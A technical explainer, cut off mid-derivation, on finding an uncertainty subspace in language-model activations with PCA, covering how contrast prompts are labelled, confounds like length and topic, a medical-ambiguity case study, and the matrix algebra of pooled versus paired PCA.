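# Finding an uncertainty direction in language model activations with principal component analysis

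## What the method measures and what it needs

A large language model writes fluent answers whether or not it can answer reliably, and uncertainty quantification looks for measures that distinguish the two cases. Most of these measures come from the model's output. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique for finding the directions along which data vary most, can produce one from inside the model. A researcher runs the model on prompts it can answer and prompts it cannot, records the vectors it computes while processing them (its activations), finds a few directions along which those vectors vary most, and scores new prompts by their position along these directions. The name "PCA-based subspace analysis" comes from unreviewed preprints of March 2026, but the parts of the procedure are older.

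### From a prompt to an activation

The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to a few thousand entries in mid-sized models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Both compute an update and add it to the vector already there:

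$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention update} + \text{feed-forward update}$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$. The running vector that collects these updates is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and position is an activation. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, describes the residual stream as the only channel through which the model's components communicate across layers and positions. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one number per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities for the next token.

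An attention head at a given position takes input only from that position and earlier ones, so in "What is the capital of France?" the vector at "capital" contains no information from the word "France". Only the vector at the last prompt token can depend on the whole prompt. The model computes this vector in a single pass over the prompt, before generating any of the answer, and uses its final-layer version to compute the probabilities for the answer's first token. Only experiments can show how much the vector reveals about an answer several sentences long.

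### Directions, projection and PCA

A direction is a vector of length 1. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products, which gives the activation's position along that direction. Suppose a toy model's activations have only two numbers each, and two history prompts and two chemistry prompts give the activations in the table below. These are already centred, meaning that the average of the four has been subtracted from each. The uncertain history prompt has the activation (3, 1), so its position along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

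| Prompt | Centred activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0.6, 0.8) | Score along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, history | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.0 | −1 |
| Certain, chemistry | (−3, −1) | −3 | −2.6 | −1 |
| Uncertain, history | (3, 1) | 3 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Uncertain, chemistry | (−3, 1) | −3 | −1.0 | 1 |
| AUC | | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

The bottom row gives the AUC, the usual measure of separation. It is the chance that a randomly picked uncertain prompt scores above a randomly picked certain one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Along (0.6, 0.8), the uncertain prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75.

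Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the table it is 9 along (1, 0) and 1 along (0, 1). PCA finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the principal components. Here the first component is (1, 0), which accounts for 90% of the variance but doesn't help find uncertainty, because it separates history from chemistry. The second component separates uncertain from certain without error. PCA uses no labels, so nothing in the calculation favours uncertainty over differences in topic, wording or length, which are called nuisance variation. Keeping several components gives a subspace, the set of all combinations of those directions, and reduces an activation with thousands of entries to a few scores.

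### Six things that share a name

The table took the labels "certain" and "uncertain" for granted. In practice somebody has to assign them, and the word covers several different conditions:

- The question has no answer. Nobody was king of France in 2020.
- The question is ambiguous. "Who won the final?" has a different answer for every final.
- The model lacks the knowledge, say of who was mayor of a small town in 1931. The question is clear and has one right answer.
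- The output probabilities are spread out. A model that has to name a desert animal can divide its probability among camels, scorpions and lizards, all of them correct.
- The wording hedges, with "probably" or "I am 90% confident". Developers can train a model to hedge more or less.
- The answer is wrong. This is a fact about the answer and the world, and it often parts company with the other five: a model may repeat a common myth with high probability, or guess correctly.

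Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested how well a single score handles several sources of uncertainty. They took questions with several valid answers and used GPT-5 to rewrite each in three forms, which human annotators checked. The first form has one right answer, the second accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third omits a key detail, so nobody can answer it without asking for clarification. Each of the 539 triplets keeps the same subject but varies the source of uncertainty. The team then ran 16 scoring methods on five models. The methods use token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, both of these, or the model's stated confidence. The team evaluated them with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 when discarding the most uncertain answers helps no more than discarding answers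 at random, and 1 when the ranking is ideal.

All 16 methods did best on the single-answer questions. Semantic Density, which combines probabilities with agreement in meaning, averaged 0.644 on those and 0.392 on questions with several right answers, while stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262. This is partly because a model that knows N equally good answers gives each one probability 1/N. The usual score, minus the logarithm of the answer's probability, is then log N instead of the 0 it would be with one right answer, even though the model isn't missing any knowledge. Ambiguous questions caused the opposite error, because the models hardly ever asked for clarification. They answered one reading of the question with high probability and consistent samples, so ambiguous questions got lower uncertainty scores than questions the models got wrong.

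None of the 16 methods uses activations, so the figures are only a reason for caution about a projection score. A direction found from unanswerable questions may respond only to unanswerability, and a direction found from several conditions grouped under one label may be hard to interpret.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

An older vocabulary has only two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) sets out the standard definitions, in which epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can shrink with more information, while aleatoric uncertainty cannot. It uses the example of a weather forecaster. If she is very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, her uncertainty about whether it will rain is roughly aleatoric. If she puts the chance at 20% but has so little data that the estimate is unreliable, her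 uncertainty about the estimate is epistemic.

The usual mathematical version relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is: 0 bits for a sure outcome, 1 bit for a fair coin. If a learner considers several candidate models $\theta$ plausible, its total uncertainty about an outcome $y$ splits into

$$\underbrace{H[p(y)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[p(y\mid\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

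The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the candidate models' individual predictions. The epistemic term, the mutual information between outcome and model, measures how much the candidates disagree.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, criticize the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They describe a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no question down to two models, one certain of yes and the other certain of no. With equal weight on each, total entropy is 1 bit and each model's own entropy is zero, so the formula counts the whole bit as epistemic, the highest value possible. But other researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible, and by that definition it is close to zero, because only two remain out of infinitely many. Aleatoric and epistemic scores are also strongly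 correlated in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the rank correlations between them were 0.8 to 0.999 for all twelve methods tested.

The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is even harder to apply to chatbots. If a question lacks a detail, the resulting uncertainty is irreducible when the model must answer immediately but reducible when it may ask for the detail. *Position* (2025), by the same three authors, argues that the popular definitions lose their meaning for such interactive agents.

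Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, attribute the confusion to having too few terms for the different concepts involved. "Aleatoric" has meant randomness in the training data, randomness in the test data, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and the first term on the right of the formula, which only estimates that remaining uncertainty and can be far off. They propose starting from a decision and a loss for getting it wrong, and defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. Squared error then gives variance, and a logarithmic loss gives entropy. Calling a direction in activation space "epistemic" therefore explains little until one knows which prompts the researchers who found it labelled uncertain, and why.

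### Why read activations at all

Researchers can estimate uncertainty without examining a model's activations. The entropy of the output probabilities takes little computation, but it is affected by wording as well as content. For example, "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them. Sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning removes that problem, but it requires more computation and fails when the samples agree on the same mistake. Asking the model for its confidence works even when its weights aren't public, though how well it works depends heavily on the model. On single-answer questions, Goloburda and colleagues measured a rejection ratio of 0.855 for the stated confidence of GPT-4.1, against 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B.

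The argument for measuring uncertainty from a model's activations, rather than its outputs, is that the activations contain more information. Liang and colleagues sort 159 papers by the point in the computation where each method takes its reading: the updates from individual components, the residual-stream vector, the token probabilities, or the meanings of sampled answers. Each stage is computed from the one before it, and each step discards some information. For example, a normalisation step rescales the final residual-stream vector before it is converted into probabilities, which discards the vector's length. The final activation therefore contains everything in the next-token probabilities, plus information they lack. That extra information may not be useful, however, and a simple method may not be able to extract it.

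The survey's own experiment suggests modest gains. Classifiers were trained to predict whether answers were correct, with features added from one observation point at a time, for three models of seven or eight billion parameters on three question sets. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the trivia set TriviaQA, features based on 20 sampled answers gave an AUC of 0.871. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.884, and then adding activations raised it to 0.908. Across all nine combinations of model and question set, probabilities and activations together added between 0.001 and 0.043 to the AUC from sampling alone, which the survey calls "real but small". On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, activations helped most with confident errors, where output probabilities are misleading.

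This is indirect evidence for the PCA procedure because the classifiers learned from labels to predict correctness, and the activations came from a pass over the finished answer. Each stage also kept the features of the stage before, so the experiment never compared activations alone with sampling. Of the 159 papers, 146 test their scores against correctness, while three use ambiguous, unanswerable or otherwise underspecified questions.

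The method computes a score from the activations at the last prompt token, which takes only one pass over the prompt. A system can therefore use the score to decline, look something up or ask the user a question before it writes anything. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on models available only through a company's interface. It also needs prompts with trustworthy labels.

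### The procedure in five steps

1. Collect a contrast set of uncertain and certain prompts, preferably in pairs that match in topic and wording, and state the rule that decides which prompt gets which label.
2. Run the model once over each prompt and save the activation at the last prompt token in a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the average activation from all of them, run PCA on the result and keep a few components. These span the uncertainty subspace.
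4. For a new prompt, take the activation at the same layer and position, subtract the same average and project it onto the subspace to get the projection score.
5. Call the prompt uncertain if its score lies above a threshold, chosen on labelled prompts that played no part in finding the subspace.

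## Choosing the uncertain and certain prompts

PCA can only find differences among the prompts a researcher supplies. If every uncertain prompt asks about an invented person, the projection score measures how closely a new prompt resembles a question about an invented person, even if the researcher calls it uncertainty. The choice of prompts therefore defines what "uncertainty" means in the rest of the analysis. Researchers have used five main rules for labelling prompts, and each introduces another difference along with uncertainty.

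| Why the prompt counts as uncertain | Uncertain prompt | Certain prompt | What the direction may measure instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer exists | What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050? | What is the fastest land animal? | Speculation, opinion, future tense |
| The name is invented or obscure | Where was the painter Odrin Valmeck born? | Where was the painter Claude Monet born? | Rare spellings, lack of fame |
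| The question is ambiguous | Who was the president in 1989? | Who was the president in 1989 in Russia? | Length, missing place names |
| The model answers wrongly | Who wrote *The Odd Women*? | Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | Topic, popularity, question format |
| The answer hedges | Is this mole dangerous? | Is the Moon smaller than the Earth? | Trained caution about health |

### Questions without an answer

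Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) built the SelfAware dataset of unanswerable and answerable questions in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They collected 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks, and kept the 1,032 that all three annotators independently judged unanswerable. They added 2,337 answerable questions from three existing question sets, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, 27% asked for a personal preference, 25% concerned open scientific debates, 23% were philosophical, 15% asked about an imagined future and 10% were math problems with too many unknowns.

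Questions matched by meaning can still differ in style. A question from Quora often invites discussion, while a trivia question calls for a name or a date, so a direction found from SelfAware may separate discussion questions from trivia questions. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) raise the more basic objection that the labels don't depend on the model. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labeled unanswerable whether the question goes to a model with one billion parameters, a model with 70 billion or a human being. A model could sort such questions perfectly by reading comprehension, without any information about the limits of its own knowledge.

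The "certain" label also fits many of SelfAware's answerable questions poorly, because the models tested could not answer them correctly. Yin and colleagues assumed that models could answer these questions because Wikipedia contains the answers. But GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions correctly in a random sample of 100 questions, and the older text-davinci-001 answered 10.61% correctly on the full set.

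Another way to make a question unanswerable is to supply a passage that lacks the answer. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) used four question sets of this kind. In one example, the passage explains that Norman architecture came before the Early Gothic, and the question asks what came after the Early Gothic. In two of the sets, the unanswerable items come from swapping the passage that holds the answer for a similar one that doesn't. The question's wording then reveals little about whether it is answerable, though the number of words it shares with the passage still might. Some labels are also wrong, and 26% of the failures that Lavi and colleagues inspected were mislabeled.

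### Invented and obscure names

Replacing a real name with a made-up one guarantees that the model has no facts to recall about it, and the rest of the sentence can stay the same. Obscure real names are less reliable because a right answer exists and a larger model may produce it. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for directions that distinguish known from unknown entities in Gemma 2 models, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few learned directions. Some of the directions it found respond to unrecognised names across several types of entity. Covering several types is useful because a direction found only from painters could reflect something specific to painters.

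Invented names also tend to break into more and rarer tokens than famous ones. A researcher can test whether this affects the direction by comparing an easy question about an invented name, such as "What letter does the name Odrin Valmeck start with?", with an unanswerable question about a famous person, such as "What did Claude Monet eat for breakfast on 3 March 1871?" If the Valmeck question gets the higher uncertainty score, the direction detects unfamiliar names.

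### Ambiguous questions and their clarified versions

Ambiguous questions are easy to turn into matched pairs, because the same question can be written with and without the missing detail. A common source is AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators wrote out the possible readings of ambiguous questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) samples 1,000 questions from it. Of these, 575 are ambiguous, and they have 2,460 clarified rewrites in total, or about 4.3 each.

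*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of ambiguous and clear questions from AmbigQA and SituatedQA. The answers to the SituatedQA questions depend on a time or place. One pair consists of "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" and a version that specifies the NBA. Linear probes trained on 400 prompts of each kind distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91% to 97% accuracy in three models of seven or eight billion parameters.

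The problem with adding a detail is that it usually makes the question longer. *FinInteract* (2026) is an extreme case because its "ambiguity direction" is the mean difference between a bare financial question and the same question followed by clarifying context, so every certain prompt is longer than its partner and ends with a different kind of text.

### Questions the model gets wrong

A researcher can also label prompts by asking the model factual questions, grading its answers, and calling a prompt uncertain if the answer was wrong. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) builds its "Idk" (for "I don't know") dataset from one model's right and wrong answers. Such labels are specific to the model that gave the answers and have to be redone for any other. They are also based on correctness, so a confident mistake counts as uncertain and a lucky guess as certain.

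Seo and colleagues measured how well the question alone predicts whether LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct will answer correctly. They trained a classifier on the output of sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters and presumably little factual knowledge. Without access to LLaMA's activations, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.826 on ParaRel, 0.701 on HotpotQA and 0.667 on Mintaka, three sets of factual questions.

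Several features of a question can help predict whether the model's answer will be marked correct, without any knowledge of the model's state. A model may be strong in science and weak in history, so the topic predicts its errors. On a question with two options, a model that guesses has a 50% chance of being right. Some answer keys are also incomplete. One lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so other correct answers count as wrong.

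Seo and colleagues rearranged ParaRel so that training and test questions came from different domains. The AUC of the sBERT classifier, which uses only the question, fell to 0.576, while that of a small neural network trained on LLaMA's activations fell from 0.888 to 0.703. The network's advantage over the sBERT classifier grew from 0.06 to 0.13, but much of its original AUC came from the topic of the questions.

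### Answers that hedge

Under this rule, a prompt is uncertain if the model's answer hedges, asks for clarification or declines. Yin and colleagues detected such answers by comparing short passages of each answer with a list of sentences that express uncertainty. They counted an answer as uncertain if any similarity was above 0.75. Their list came from GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, so it may miss phrases that other models tend to use.

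In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge and ran PCA on 100 ambiguous questions that the model under study had declined or queried and 100 clear questions that it had answered directly. The groups differ in both the ambiguity of the questions and the model's behaviour, so the resulting direction can reflect either. Comparing ambiguous questions that the model declined with ones that it answered would isolate the behaviour. But developers train models to be careful about some subjects, so a direction found from hedged answers may still reflect that training more than a lack of knowledge.

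### Matching the prompts

Pairing removes whatever the two prompts have in common. If an activation were simply a sum of contributions, the difference within pair $i$ would be

$$h_i^{\text{uncertain}} - h_i^{\text{certain}} = (\text{topic}_i - \text{topic}_i) + \text{uncertainty} + \text{length} + \text{wording}$$

Here the last three terms are differences between the two prompts. The topic cancels, which also changes what PCA finds when run on the differences. But if the uncertain prompt is always shorter, the difference in length won't cancel, even over a thousand pairs.

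The solution is to vary prompt length independently of the label. For example, "Who was the president in 1989, the year the Berlin Wall fell?" is longer than "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" but still ambiguous. If the uncertain prompt is longer in half the pairs, the average difference in length can be brought close to zero. Numbers, names, question words and tense can be balanced in the same way. Where no natural pairs exist, topics also need balancing, so that history questions, for instance, make up the same share of both groups.

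### Choosing the token

The activation at the last prompt token can reflect the whole question, but a fair comparison needs that token to be the same in every prompt. If uncertain prompts end in a question mark and certain ones in a full stop, the direction may reflect the difference in punctuation. This is easy to avoid with chat models because the same fixed template follows every user message. Lavi and colleagues took their activations from the template tokens, which come after both the passage and the question.

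Zhang and colleagues instead averaged the activations over all tokens of the prompt. This dilutes the difference they sought, because a model computes identical activations for the opening words that two paired prompts share. It can also make the average depend on prompt length. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few entries of the activation at the first token, and in some models at punctuation marks, are very large and nearly constant across texts. In Mixtral-8x7B the largest entry is about 7,100, while the median is 0.3. If only the first token has this value, averaging over ten tokens gives roughly 710, and over fourteen, 507. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, confirmed that the special token at the start of a text always has such entries in Llama-3-8B, and that it has them in Mistral-7B when placed first.

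Prompt length may explain part of what Zhang and colleagues found. In Mistral 7B, entry 2070 of the averaged activation was nearly enough on its own to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones in both datasets. Entry 2070 is also one of the two where Sun and colleagues found enormous values in Mixtral-8x7B, a related model from the same company. A probe on that entry could be measuring the length of the prompt. This isn't proof, because the two findings come from different models, but comparing the probe with a plain token count would show whether length explains the result.

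### Controls

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. A linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of 800 prompts if each activation has 4,096 entries, so perfect accuracy on the training prompts is not evidence of an uncertainty direction. On new prompts, shuffled labels should give an AUC near 0.5. A higher AUC suggests a leak, such as putting rewrites of one question in both the training and test sets, or using the test results to pick the best of 32 layers. The control also applies to PCA, which uses no labels itself, because labels are used to choose the component, sign and threshold. Shuffling can't expose a difference in length between the uncertain and certain prompts, because it also breaks the link between label and length.

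To test whether the projection reflects something internal to the model, a researcher needs a baseline classifier that uses only the surface of the prompt, such as its length, words and perhaps punctuation. If this classifier reaches an AUC of 0.95, an AUC of 0.97 for the projection is weak evidence of anything internal. The sBERT classifier of Seo and colleagues is a stricter baseline because it also picks up topic and question type.

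A topic-matched test set removes topic as an explanation. AmbigQA can also help test whether the direction only tracks added detail. The sample in *Knowing but Not Showing* includes 575 ambiguous questions and 425 that were already unambiguous, so no detail was added to clarify them. If a direction found from ambiguous questions paired with their clarified versions also separates these two groups, added detail becomes a less likely explanation.

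The most informative control is to test the direction on a held-out dataset whose certain and uncertain prompts were chosen by a different rule. Lavi and colleagues found their directions using questions about passages, then applied them to SelfAware, which has no passages and includes many questions of opinion. The directions still separated answerable from unanswerable questions, which peculiarities of the passages can't easily explain. Transfer between AmbigQA and SituatedQA is weaker evidence, because clarifying a question makes it longer in both datasets, so a direction that tracked length could also transfer.

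### When every uncertain prompt is about the future

Suppose a researcher pairs questions such as "Who will win the 2050 World Cup?" with ones such as "Who won the 1950 World Cup?". The uncertain prompts are all unanswerable, but they are also all about the future. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, the first number is 4 for future questions and −4 for past ones, and the second is 3 for unanswerable questions and −3 for answerable ones. The mean difference between the uncertain and certain prompts is (8, 6), which gives the direction (0.8, 0.6).

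| Question | Activation | Score along (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Who will win the 2050 World Cup? (uncertain, future) | (4, 3) | 5 |
| Who won the 1950 World Cup? (certain, past) | (−4, −3) | −5 |
| In what year will the Moon landing of 1969 be 100 years old? (certain, future) | (4, −3) | 1.4 |
| What did Julius Caesar eat on his tenth birthday? (uncertain, past) | (−4, 3) | −1.4 |

The AUC is 1 on World Cup questions, so held-out questions of the same kind won't reveal a problem. It is 0 on the other two questions, because a simple arithmetic question about the future scores higher than a question about Caesar that nobody can answer. A contrast set with equal numbers of all four kinds would give a mean difference of (0, 6) and the direction (0, 1), which separates the uncertain questions from the certain ones. Tense would still be the first principal component of that set, since its variance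 is 16 against 9 for uncertainty, so a balanced set doesn't remove the need to choose the right component.

### A worked case: ambiguous medical questions

In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used paired construction on a large scale. They took multiple-choice medical questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedExQA and had GPT-4o make each one ambiguous by leaving out clinical details, using vaguer words or introducing a mild contradiction. Two people each checked 200 rewrites and judged that 97.5% kept the topic, 96% were really ambiguous and 99% were in fluent English. Their benchmark, CV-MedBench, has 1,600 training questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, and 5,029 test questions from those two sets and MedExQA, which covers specialties such as occupational therapy. Each question appears in its original and ambiguous versions.

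The team ran two general models and two biomedical ones and saved the activation at the final prompt token in every layer. When they projected these activations onto two principal components, the clear and ambiguous questions formed separate clusters in several layers. They used PCA only for these plots. To get the scores, they trained a linear probe at each layer, labeling rewritten questions 1 and original questions 0, and kept the layer with the highest AUC. The main results used 30% of the training data, or 960 prompts.

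The table gives the probe's AUC on each test set, with the best AUC from six other methods in brackets. Those methods use token probabilities, repeated sampling, attention patterns or the model's own rating of how clear the question is.

| Model | Layer | MedQA | MedMCQA | MedExQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9 | 1.000 (0.828) | 1.000 (0.719) | 0.999 (0.706) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 0.989 (0.749) | 0.969 (0.601) | 0.887 (0.650) |
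| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 11 | 0.998 (0.634) | 0.991 (0.583) | 0.955 (0.591) |
| BioMistral-7B | 30 | 1.000 (0.755) | 0.996 (0.536) | 0.978 (0.641) |

When the probe was trained on questions from only one source, its AUC on the other sources stayed above 0.85. The probe also beat the other methods with only 64 training prompts, but the comparison is uneven. Only the probe was trained on examples of GPT-4o's rewriting, and most of the other methods estimate uncertainty about the answer, which can have causes other than ambiguity.

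The example pair from Liu and colleagues differs in more than ambiguity, although they describe ambiguity as the only difference within their pairs. The clear version is 95 words long and describes a 23-year-old pregnant woman with burning on urination, including her temperature, blood pressure, pulse and physical examination results. The ambiguous version has 37 words, no numbers and no clinical terms, and ends by asking for the best way "to help her". A probe could separate these two by length, digits or medical vocabulary. It could also separate exam questions from GPT-4o's prose, since only the ambiguous versions went through GPT-4o.

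The tests on new data don't rule out these explanations, because the same rewriting prompt produced the ambiguous questions in all three sources. In the paper's case study, a 16-word question about a rash scored 0.82 and a 33-word version with more detail scored 0.39, so length could also explain that difference. The human checks covered topic, ambiguity and fluency, but not length or style. Liu and colleagues report no baseline that uses only length or words, so we don't know how much of the near-perfect AUC comes from ambiguity.

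They also tested whether the score is useful by replacing each ambiguous question the probe flagged with the clear original, as if a user had supplied the missing details. The models' accuracy on the multiple-choice answers rose by 9.48 percentage points on average. This shows that the missing details matter to the answer, but it is little evidence that the probe can tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Every question in the test was ambiguous, so a system that flagged all of them would have gained the full benefit of clarification.

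Two additions to the contrast set would make the result much easier to interpret. GPT-4o could rewrite the clear questions in everyday language while keeping every relevant fact, so that some certain prompts share the style of the uncertain ones. It could also write long, technical questions that omit the one fact the answer depends on. If the probe still gave the incomplete questions higher scores, length and clinical vocabulary could not explain the difference.

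## Computing the subspace with PCA

Once a researcher has a contrast set and one saved activation per prompt, computing the subspace takes a few lines of code. The researcher can run PCA on all the activations, on those from uncertain prompts alone, or on the differences within matched pairs, and these choices can give three different first components for the same prompts.

### The algorithm

Suppose there are $n$ prompts, each activation $h_i$ has $d$ entries, and the average activation is $\bar h$. The centred activations form the rows of an $n \times d$ data matrix $X$. The singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation that exists for every matrix, then gives

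$$X = \begin{pmatrix}(h_1-\bar h)^\top\\ \vdots\\ (h_n-\bar h)^\top\end{pmatrix} = U S V^\top$$

The columns of $V$, called the right singular vectors, are the principal components $v_1, v_2, \ldots$. The diagonal of $S$ holds the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \ldots$, and the variance of the data along $v_j$ is $s_j^2/n$. The first $k$ columns of $V$ form a matrix $V_k$ and span the subspace. A new prompt with activation $h$ gets $k$ scores:

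$$z = V_k^\top (h - \bar h)$$

To see why these vectors maximise variance, we write the variance along a direction $w$ as $w^\top C w$, where $C = X^\top X/n$ is the covariance matrix. Maximising this over vectors of length 1 gives $Cw = \lambda w$. So $w$ must be an eigenvector of $C$, a vector that $C$ rescales without turning, and $\lambda$ is the variance along it. Substituting $X = USV^\top$ into $C$ shows that its eigenvectors are the columns of $V$.

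With 4,096 entries per activation, $C$ would have almost 17 million entries, but we don't need to compute it. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (Honeine, 2014) shows how to get the components from the matrix of inner products between activations, which is only 200 × 200 for 200 prompts. Every component with nonzero variance is a weighted sum of the centred activations, so there are at most 199 such components, and none can point in a direction in which the activations don't differ.

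Honeine also gives the exact effect of centring. Without it, the calculation uses the second-moment matrix, which is the covariance matrix plus a term for the average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i h_i^\top = C + \bar h\,\bar h^\top$$

If the average activation is long compared with the spread around it, the first singular vector of the raw activations points roughly along the average. All prompts have similar scores on that direction, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Centring the activations avoids this problem by removing the average. But centring the differences between uncertain and certain prompts would remove the average difference, which is what the researcher is looking for.

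### An example with three axes

The consequences are easiest to see in a toy model with three numbers per activation. The contrast set has many matched pairs, half of the prompts are uncertain, and the axes vary independently.

- Axis 1 is uncertainty. Uncertain prompts average 1 and certain prompts average −1, a gap of 2, and the variance within each group is 1.
- Axis 2 is topic. Its variance is 9, and both prompts in a pair have the same value.
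- Axis 3 is wording. Its variance is 1.5, its average is the same in both groups, and the two prompts in a pair have unrelated values.

One pair might have the activations (1.5, 3, 0.5) and (−1, 3, −1). Their difference is (2.5, 0, 1.5), which removes the topic but not the wording. The table shows the variance on each axis for each matrix a researcher might use for PCA. For uncentred differences, it shows the second moment, which is the average of the squared values. The last column gives the AUC of the first component, assuming normally distributed scores.

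| Rows of the matrix | Uncertainty | Topic | Wording | First component | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts pooled, centred | 2 | 9 | 1.5 | Topic | 0.5 |
| Uncertain prompts only, centred | 1 | 9 | 1.5 | Topic | 0.5 |
| Pair differences, centred | 2 | 0 | 3 | Wording | 0.5 |
| Pair differences, uncentred or with random signs | 6 | 0 | 3 | Uncertainty | 0.92 |

Only the last matrix gives a useful first component, although the prompts are the same in every row.

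### All prompts pooled

Let $p$ be the share of uncertain prompts and $\delta$ the mean difference. The average over all prompts lies between the two group averages. Measured from it, the uncertain average is at $(1-p)\delta$ and the certain average at $-p\delta$. Each group's spread around the overall average is its own covariance, $\Sigma_u$ or $\Sigma_c$, plus a term for the distance between the two averages. Weighting the groups by size gives

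$$C = p\left[\Sigma_u + (1-p)^2\delta\delta^\top\right] + (1-p)\left[\Sigma_c + p^2\delta\delta^\top\right] = \Sigma_W + p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top$$

Here $\Sigma_W = p\Sigma_u + (1-p)\Sigma_c$ is the within-class covariance, the variation among prompts with the same label. The outer product $\delta\delta^\top$ adds variance only along the mean difference.

If the variation along $\delta$ is uncorrelated with the variation at right angles to it, the first component follows the mean difference when

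$$\sigma_\delta^2 + p(1-p)\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2 > \sigma_{\max}^2$$

where $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the within-class variance along $\delta$ and $\sigma_{\max}^2$ is the largest within-class variance at right angles to it. In the example the left side is 1 + ¼ × 4 = 2 and the right side is 9. The gap would have to be more than 5.7 instead of 2 before uncertainty came first. Unequal groups make this harder, because $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 to 0.09 when only one prompt in ten is uncertain, and the gap must then be more than 9.4.

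When the groups are unequal in size, the researcher can subtract the midpoint between the two group averages instead of the average over all prompts, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does. The gap then contributes $\delta\delta^\top/4$ regardless of group size. Most PCA software subtracts the overall average automatically, which would undo this correction, so the researcher has to run the singular value decomposition directly.

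When the groups also differ a little in topic, the first component tilts. Solving $Cw = \lambda w$ for this case gives

$$w \propto (\lambda I - \Sigma_W)^{-1}\delta$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance along the component. The inverse matrix gives extra weight to axes on which the prompts vary a lot anyway. Suppose uncertain prompts also score 1 higher on the topic axis, so the mean difference is (2, 1, 0). The first component is then about (0.07, 1.00, 0), almost pure topic, yet it separates the labels with an AUC of about 0.6. A researcher who saw only that number might conclude that PCA had found a weak uncertainty direction.

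### Uncertain prompts only

An "uncertainty subspace" computed with PCA from the activations of uncertain prompts alone describes how those prompts differ from each other, because centring removes the gap between uncertain and certain prompts. For instance, a component may separate questions about the future from questions about invented painters. In the toy model, uncertainty has the smallest variance of the three axes.

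The result changes if the researcher subtracts the average certain activation and doesn't centre again. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect changes to their own activations, lists a method of this type among several ways of finding a concept's direction. The method takes the first principal component of the concept's activations "centered on baseline", using 17 prompt templates per concept. In the toy model, this would raise the second moment on the uncertainty axis to 1 + 2² = 5. Topic would still come first with 9, but uncertainty would overtake it with a gap of 2.9, about half of what pooled PCA needs. If the software centres the data again, the second moment on the uncertainty axis falls back to 1.

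### Differences within pairs

Pairing gets rid of the topic axis. Researchers at EleutherAI, an AI research group, expand the covariance of the differences in the same way as the variance of the difference between two ordinary numbers. For the difference $d = u - c$ between an uncertain prompt's activation $u$ and its partner's activation $c$, this gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(d) = \Sigma_u + \Sigma_c - \mathrm{Cov}(u,c) - \mathrm{Cov}(c,u)$$

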